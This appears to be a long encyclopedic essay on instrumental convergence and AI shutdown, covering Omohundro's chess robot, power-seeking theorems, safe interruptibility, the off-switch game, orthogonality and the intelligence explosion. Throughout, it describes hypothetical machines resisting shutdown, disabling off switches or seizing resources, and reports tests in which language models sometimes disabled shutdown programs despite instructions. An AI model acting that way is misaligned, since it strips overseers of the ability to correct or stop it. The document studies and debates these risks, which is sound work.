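In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals would still acquire harmful instrumental goals. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

One of Omohundro's examples was a chess-playing robot. He later described it in more detail in the post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he gave it a utility function that counts only its wins against strong opponents, so more wins are always better. The post includes part of his paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), and a press release about that paper brought the robot to public attention.

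Omohundro began with an answer that roboticists often give to nervous onlookers: "We can always unplug it!" An unplugged chess robot wins no more games, so a plan that prevents unplugging has a higher expected utility than one that allows it. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, stopping him permanently has an even higher expected utility, because the utility function gives no weight to his life.

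Alan Turing had mentioned the same safeguard in his 1951 radio talk, describing it as "turning off the power at strategic moments". It works well for machines that cannot foresee or prevent it, which includes nearly all machines so far. Russell objected to relying on it for much more capable ones. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he complained that people proposed to switch such machines off as if the machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility".

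Omohundro derived several other drives from the same robot example. Bostrom drew up a similar list, first in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence*. He called these *convergent* instrumental goals because they would help agents with very different final goals in very different situations.

| Instrumental goal | How it helps the chess robot | Nearest item on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | It can play more games | Self-preservation |
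| Keeping its goal | A robot that people alter to play checkers as well would play less chess | Goal preservation |
| Gaining resources | It can buy computing power, chess books and tutors | Resource acquisition |
| Improving itself | Better algorithms win more games | Cognitive enhancement |
| Using resources efficiently | It gets more computation from each unit of energy | Technological advancement |
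| Copying itself | Copies can play too, and losing one matters less | None |

Omohundro expected the robot to rob banks and break into other people's machines if that was the best way to get money or computers, though neither is part of its goal. He compared its behaviour to that of "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He proposed building cooperative goals into such systems and creating laws to restrain them, much as societies restrain people.

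The drives have exceptions. Omohundro suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. A system whose only goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on. He considered such cases rare. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each drive to a single conditional. For example, if a robot's goal is to play good chess and something helps with that, the robot should try to get it. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic.

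### When self-protection pays

Whether a particular machine has a reason to protect itself depends on how much it would gain and lose by doing so. Suppose the chess robot would win an average of 600 games over its working life if it stayed on, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will unplug it before its first game. Its expected total is then 0.9 × 600 = 540 wins. Securing its power supply would remove the risk but take up playing time worth 5 wins, leaving an expected total of 595. A robot that maximises expected wins would therefore take the precaution.

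In general, if p is the probability that someone unplugs the robot, W is the number of wins at stake and c is the cost of the precaution in wins, the precaution pays when

p × W > c

When the robot could lose 600 wins, even a 1 percent risk makes the precaution worthwhile, because the robot would lose an average of 6 wins to the risk and only 5 to the precaution.

If the robot's goal covers only one game, in which it expects 0.6 wins, a 10 percent risk of being switched off lowers that expectation by 0.06 wins. Giving up 5 wins to avoid the risk would be absurd. At that risk, the precaution is worthwhile only when more than 50 wins are at stake, or about 83 games. The argument therefore assumes a long *horizon*, the stretch of future that counts towards the goal. But a short horizon protects people only if resisting would lose the robot more wins than it saves. If the robot could disable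 its switch with one command and lose only 0.01 wins, it would have a reason to do so even for a single game.

The calculation also assumes that resistance carries no penalty. If the designers subtract 100 points whenever the robot interferes with its switch, the robot gets 495 points for securing the power supply, less than the 540 it gets for leaving the switch alone. Any penalty above 55 would have this effect. The designers then have to define interference, and they may leave something out. The robot might copy itself to another building, or persuade the roboticist to go home, without touching the switch.

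Tampering with the off switch is also worthwhile only if the robot is likely enough to succeed. Suppose people will certainly unplug it if they catch it tampering. An attempt that succeeds with probability q is then worth 595 × q wins on average, which exceeds 540 only if q is above about 0.91. A weaker robot does better by leaving the switch alone, so its owners could learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if its chances improved.

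Real chess programs do not resist being switched off because they only compare moves on a board, and none of those moves can protect their power supply. To resist, Omohundro's robot needs a model of the world that includes itself, its off switch and the people near it.

Finally, the argument assumes that no other machine can do the robot's job. Suppose the utility function counts wins by any chess robot, and the roboticist wants to install a newer model that would win 700 games. The old robot would then score higher by letting him replace it.

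### Attempts at a proof

Several researchers have tried to replace the chess robot example with a general theorem. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made up of separate regions, where an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another, and extra resources only add to its options. The paper proves that if the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and can do better elsewhere with the resources it would gain there, all of its best plans involve taking them. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger than the loss there.

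They illustrated this with a toy universe in which each region contains a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent does not care about, and a region it does care about contains four 0s. The agent burns the people's four bits and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s. If the agent gives the people's region some weight, it still sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, and the people may have wanted neither.

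Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several critics. The agent in the model leaves a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, however plentiful resources are elsewhere. This answers critics who had argued that powerful machines would leave people alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. The agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking by force or other means, which answers those who had argued that machines would cooperate because trade is useful.

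Another objection was that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. The reply was that someone playing a much stronger chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

They admitted that their theorems were not mathematically difficult, and the conclusion follows quickly from the assumptions that resources never hurt and that the agent cares little about people. Their agent finds the best possible plan, which no real machine can do. The agent is also not part of the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for example through a rule that the agent loses its useful actions when a certain region enters a certain state.

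Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) dealt more directly with shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They kept the rules of an environment fixed and asked what the best behaviour would be under different reward functions. Suppose an agent reaches a fork. One path leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay for ever. If it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, it should go wherever the reward is highest and stay there. If the four rewards are random and independent, shutdown has the highest reward in one case out of four, so the agent avoids it in the other three. With 999 rooms, the agent avoids shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000.

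Their proof takes any reward function, which need not be random, and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. It shows that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They applied this to the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. An agent that stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes, so it should avoid the ghost under most reward functions, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

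A long horizon matters here too. If an agent cares only about its next reward, and rewards are random, both paths at the fork are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues also noted that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and that even systems with superhuman skill rarely behave optimally. They counted every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers choose reward functions with some care. They also did not formally explain when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

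### What the philosophers dispute

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argued that such theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. In 2024 another philosopher, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, challenged the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try because he values his time more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible likewise has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

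Gallow also asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. When it chooses between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either. When it has more than two options, he found that it tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, because an act with a certain result can lead to the agent's favourite outcome, while the value of an act that might lead anywhere is an average over all the outcomes. It also tends to keep its desires as they are and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

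Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, was more sympathetic to Omohundro and Bostrom. He measured an agent's power by its *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually produce that same lottery by doing nothing, and can produce others too, so survival counts as a gain in power.

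Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that an agent that does nothing produces the same outcomes as one that no longer exists. Gallow counts the agent's choice as part of the outcome, so an agent might prefer being off to being on and idle. Such a preference is logically possible, but it would be odd for a designer to build it in by accident.

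Tarsney also proved that his result has a serious limit. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither choice's set of lotteries contains the other's. A chess robot that spends the night breaking into a bank gives up the games it could have played that night. In such cases, we cannot use the agent's power to predict what it will do unless we know its goals. Tarsney found that his results were more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything has given up very little. The argument is therefore stronger for the superintelligent machines Bostrom had in mind than for less capable ones.

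*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show that machines would disempower humanity. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the claim, which Gallow accepts, that agents will protect their goals. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep the goals it has.

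Much of this debate concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. An engineer who knows a machine's goal, time horizon and options can work out directly whether resistance would help it achieve that goal, as in the example of the 600 wins, and sometimes it would not.

### Are these human instincts?

Many AI researchers thought the argument projected human psychology onto machines. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in a 2015 interview that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. Steven Pinker argued the same year that disaster scenarios gave machines the mentality of a domineering man. In their view, people fear death and seek power because evolution favoured those traits, and machines did not evolve.

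Omohundro had heard this objection many times. He recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that his view of intelligence was not "feminine" enough, or that his argument applied only to evolved or emotional systems. He replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria.

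These examples do not help him much, because each one either evolved or is made up of creatures that did. The calculation is a better answer, because the chess robot's 595 wins exceed its 540 even if it did not evolve and fears nothing. Russell made the same point with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off.

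LeCun's objection is stronger as a point about design. Engineers don't have to build a machine with a single goal, a long planning horizon and a detailed model of its own off switch. If the danger depends on that combination, they can try to change part of it, and two papers in 2016 proposed ways to do so.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Some earlier proposals compensated the machine for being switched off. If the chess robot receives credit for 600 wins whenever someone unplugs it, it expects 600 wins either way and has no reason to give up 5 wins to protect itself. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the credit is too high, say 700 wins, the robot will try to get people to unplug it.

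Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford took a different approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper is about how human interruptions affect what a machine learns by trial and error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on AI risk, announced it on 1 June 2016 in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do a job that matters more to its owners, carrying boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5 per attempt, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. Its owners only wanted to keep it dry, but they have taught it to avoid the more important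 job. A robot might learn to disable the button that people use to interrupt it in the same way.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, so that it would not count as a fact about rain or warehouses. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, called Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, but they measure what comes next differently:

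- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action available in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot *actually* takes next.

Once the robot is outside, the best available action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore assigns going outside a value of 1, however often people override the robot, and the robot chooses it over sorting boxes. Sarsa averages the actual outcomes, including the overrides, and assigns it 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not, though a small change to Sarsa fixes it. They also proved that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, could have the same property in a very wide class of environments. They offered this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist interruption.

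The proof applies only if the designers have already written a correct reward function. For Q-learning and Sarsa, it also assumes that the robot can always return to any situation it has left, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether the result extended to *policy-search* methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. Developers now use such methods for much of the reinforcement learning they apply to language models.

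A robot that ignores the possibility of interruption may also be inconvenient. If its owners switch it off at two o'clock every night, they would want it to finish or secure its work first. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

### Russell's three principles

Russell preferred a machine that takes the off switch into account and has a reason not to disable it. He proposed such a design in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and summed it up in three principles in his Scientific American article: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, with no built-in goal of protecting itself; it is uncertain at first what those values are; and it learns about them from people's choices.

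The machine's uncertainty about what people value gives it a reason to leave its off switch working. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine has evidence that it was about to do something the person would dislike. Letting the person stop it then serves its purpose, which is to give people what they value.

Russell expected machines to have difficulty learning human values from people's behavior. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their choices do not always reflect their values. They also disagree with one another, and some are evil and should not serve as examples. But he expected commercial pressure to help. He wrote that if a domestic robot cooked the family cat because it did not understand the animal's sentimental value, the whole industry would go out of business.

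### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues turned the first two principles into mathematics that November in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot has thought of an action but does not know how much the human will value it. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

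Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's expected scores are:

- *Acting:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- *Switching off:* 0
- *Deferring to a human who never errs:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the robot's best option because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The human's decision gives the robot information, and free information cannot make a rational agent worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

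The result depends on how the switch is connected to the human's values. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether its action was good or bad, the event would carry no information about the action, and the robot could never do better by waiting for it than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action the robot proposes. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

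0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

| Human error rate (e) | Value of deferring | Value of acting | The robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot should defer as long as the human errs less than 40 percent of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so deferring is better whenever e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 95 percent sure should defer only to a human who errs less than 5 percent of the time. As the robot learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to let them stop it.

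Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot that wrongly believes it understands people's values will treat sensible adults the same way, and they may be unable to switch it off when they need to.

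Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if designers exaggerate its uncertainty to keep it permanently unsure, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing. Its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from, so oversight may be harder to maintain in systems that make complicated decisions.

The game is also very simple. It has one decision, and the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. The largest assumption is that the designers have somehow already given the robot the purpose of serving the human. Omohundro's chess robot has no such purpose. It could be very uncertain about what the roboticist wants and still have a reason to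 stop him, because his wishes do not affect its score.

### How language models respond to shutdown

Researchers have since tested the argument on language models. In one common design from 2025 and 2026, they give a model a series of small tasks on a computer and tell it that the computer will shut down before the tasks are finished. Several leading models have sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on with the tasks.

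Nobody had programmed these models to protect themselves, which counts against LeCun's claim that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to. The tests provide less evidence about whether human instincts are involved, because the models learned from text written by people who fear death.

The instructions explain much of the behaviour. The researchers had told the models to complete the tasks, and a model could treat the shutdown as an obstacle. Most models interfered much less often once the researchers also told them to allow the shutdown, and some stopped entirely when the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority over the tasks. But a few models still interfered in some trials despite a plain instruction to allow the shutdown, and interference became more common when researchers told a model that it would never run again.

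A model can also misunderstand its instructions and protect itself at the same time. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its tasks is protecting itself for the same reason as the chess robot. The tasks last only minutes, but this short horizon does little to prevent resistance, because resisting takes a single command. The main difference is that a clear sentence in the instructions usually changes what the models do, whereas the chess robot would have no reason to obey it.

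## From accidents to catastrophe: the premises about superintelligence

A machine may drain a river if its objective leaves the river out. A machine that disables its off switch to finish a task may be a nuisance, or cause a serious accident if it runs a factory. In both cases people would normally find the fault and repair or replace the machine. Neither argument alone gives a reason to expect human extinction.

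Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, thought that a capable machine's goals might not match human values, and that it would try to stay switched on and gather resources. But in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he conceded that "these points alone don't establish" a serious threat to humanity's existence. He wrote that the technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might act in time, as they had on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

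The case for catastrophe therefore needs further premises. Writers divide it up differently, but one version runs:

1. Machines far more capable than people are possible, and someone will build one.
2. Greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine good goals.
3. At least one such machine will have a goal that conflicts with human survival.
4. The gap between machine and human abilities will open faster than people can respond.
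5. People will be unable to undo an error made at that level.

The premise about conflicting goals rests on the arguments about omitted values and instrumental goals. The other four are new.

### Machines far more capable than people

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two reasons to think that machines could at least match human intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. The brain also appears to be a physical system that obeys laws, so a detailed enough simulation of it should behave the same way. Chalmers argued that machines could then surpass human intelligence because engineers can usually improve a method once it works. Human reproduction is an exception in his account, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

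Bostrom gave more specific reasons in *Superintelligence*, which Brundage reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). People can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also suggested that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. In Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Graves of MIRI added that a human brain, unlike a computer, has to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy.

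Few critics claimed that such machines were impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards machines with intentions. With spectacular luck, he wrote, a machine with the intentions of a lizard might exist within thirty years, and it would be a useful tool. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", since nobody had any idea how to begin building it. He complained that alarmists kept switching between two senses of "could". Someone who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, but the same person could be a butterfly dreaming of being human only in the sense that it is logically possible.

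Both men were judging the technology of their time, which has since changed a great deal. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

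AI systems also work for much longer without help. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

None of these systems is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its best public model did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, the best agent did so on only 2.5 percent. Given this progress, Floridi's claim that nobody knows how to begin is no longer tenable.

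These results do not answer a different objection, which Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, raised in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He said that nobody can define intelligence well, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can keep rising. He also said that even a large advantage in intelligence may not bring power. Stephen Hawking, for example, could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out in the 1930s to kill emus that were damaging farms, the emus scattered and the soldiers failed.

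These examples are good evidence that the more intelligent side can lose a particular contest, but weaker evidence about who has control in the long run, since people decide where most cats live and how much land emus have. Whether a machine could gain similar control over people depends on what people connect it to and how much time they have to react.

### Intelligence and good goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise and therefore kind, although many people expect it to be. His *orthogonality thesis* describes intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any level of intelligence could therefore be combined with nearly any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about counting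 the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He illustrated the point with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and an excellent planner with a strange goal can change the world a great deal.

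The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no discovery about morality could by itself change what a machine does. Bostrom welcomed this support but did not rely on it. He argued that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have a stronger opposing desire, or might be extremely good at planning yet never acquire those beliefs.

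If intelligence is defined this way, the thesis is hard to deny but establishes rather little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then proceed as though they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in a footnote, where he wrote that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible and does not imply that any of them would be easy to build.

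He also said that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This looks doubtful for language models, which pick up human concerns from their training text. A developer would have to work hard to remove all of them. But the case for catastrophe requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, which can be true even if good goals are easier to produce than he thought.

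Cegłowski rejected the thesis for a different reason. He expected complex minds to have complex motives, so that a real paperclip maximiser would spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online. He may be right about the complexity, but people also have complex motives, and their history of harming one another and other species suggests that such motives do not keep others safe.

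### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The most careful attack on the argument's logic came from the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accepted both the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control and the orthogonality thesis, each under its most charitable reading. Their complaint was that the two readings differ:

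- Machines escape control because they have *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having.
- Goals vary freely with *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to find good means to a given end.

If the word changes meaning between premises, the conclusion does not follow. An argument would fail in the same way if "bank" meant a river bank in one premise and a savings bank in another.

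Müller and Cannon doubted that the obvious repair, using instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, would work, because a chess program becomes dangerous only if it can consider the world beyond the game. They compared this with the difference between a foot soldier, who carries out an order as well as he can, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They asked why a machine that can reason this broadly would stop short of considering whether its own goal is any good.

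Müller and Cannon illustrated the puzzle with a superintelligent program that plays Go. Believers in the risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and perhaps "I should kill all humans", but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon could see no principle that would explain why it would have the first two thoughts but not the third.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agreed that a superintelligence could consider all these thoughts, but considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent mind, for example, is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. To judge whether killing everyone would be bad, the Go program needs some standard of badness. If its only standard is the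 number of games it wins, and the killing would not change that number, it will conclude that the killing would not be bad.

A paperclip maximiser that considers caring about ecosystems instead will compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it will therefore usually keep the goal it has.

Häggström described a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A stronger machine, whose goal is to protect ecosystems, threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems instead, the stronger machine promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

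This reply assumes that the machine has no standard except its own goal, and Häggström admitted that this made part of his reasoning slightly circular. For Müller and Cannon to be right, he argued, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and anyone who knew them would have to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Häggström was sceptical of the combination but would not give it a probability of zero, so he thought the possibility that it holds lowers the risk without removing it.

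Even the full combination might not save anyone. Bostrom had considered that morality might truly require creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed this morality might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which the machine would use almost all of the accessible universe for this purpose and leave the Milky Way to people.

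Häggström's argument is stronger where a machine has a fixed goal that it applies to every question. The paperclip maximiser is such a machine, but language models fit the description less well. Training gives them a mixture of tendencies instead of a single written goal, and users can sometimes talk them out of one and into another. Reflection might improve such a system or make it worse. Müller and Cannon ended by accepting that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, "perhaps" even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They denied only that this damage would come from a superintelligence.

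### The intelligence explosion

If machines improved slowly, people could study each generation before building the next. The argument that they might not have time goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

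Good opens the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, but only if the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Later writers often quote the passage without that condition, though most of the debate since 2014 has been about whether anyone can meet it.

Good's reasoning depends on an assumption that Chalmers identified and called the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off at about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers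 thought such diminishing returns were among the most promising grounds for opposing the argument.

Faster computers could add to the effect. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines running on those computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the process well before speeds became infinite, but Chalmers saw little reason to think they would stop it near the human level.

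Bostrom put the matter as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. Once a system supplies most of the effort to improve itself, every gain adds to that effort. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition but took a fast or moderate one very seriously.

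Brundage collected several objections to this. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence meant having many good mental tools, so he saw no single place where one project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world combined. Katja Grace, a researcher who had gone through Bostrom's book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio thought that AI might hit a wall of complexity that also limits brains, which could explain why whales and elephants are not exceptionally intelligent despite their large brains.

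Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, has argued at length for diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains in performance.

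This is strong evidence against expecting much from hardware alone. Its implications for intelligence are less clear, because they depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year appears to improve steadily, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that changing the measure of intelligence can make the argument for an explosion succeed or fail.

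### Is AI speeding up its own development?

For fifty years nobody could test Good's idea because no machine did a significant share of AI research, but some now do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

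The following month, Google DeepMind reported the opposite experience, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). It had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

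The two reports are easier to reconcile than they look, because one is about how much of the work AI does and the other is about how fast the work goes. Suppose AI instantly finishes 26 days' worth of a 100-day project. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI instantly does a share s of the work, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed compared with before |
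|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The table leaves out, among other things, the time AI takes to work and the time researchers spend waiting for experiments that need scarce computing power. But it shows why a laboratory could hand over much of its research to AI and notice little change, and why automating the last few percent could matter more than automating all the rest. Google DeepMind's steady progress in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people did almost none of the work.

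METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the ability of OpenAI's base models to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. This shows an acceleration at one company, but not how much of it AI caused or whether it will last.

### Could people undo the mistake?

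People have survived most of their technological errors because they could correct them. Graves argued that they might not be able to correct a superintelligence, and compared the problem to repairing a distant space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software, but not if a fault stops its antenna from receiving signals or breaks the program that installs updates. A superintelligent machine might also block the update to keep its goal.

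A superintelligent machine's earlier good behavior might give little warning of later harm. Bostrom pointed out that a machine whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it ever expected to produce more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

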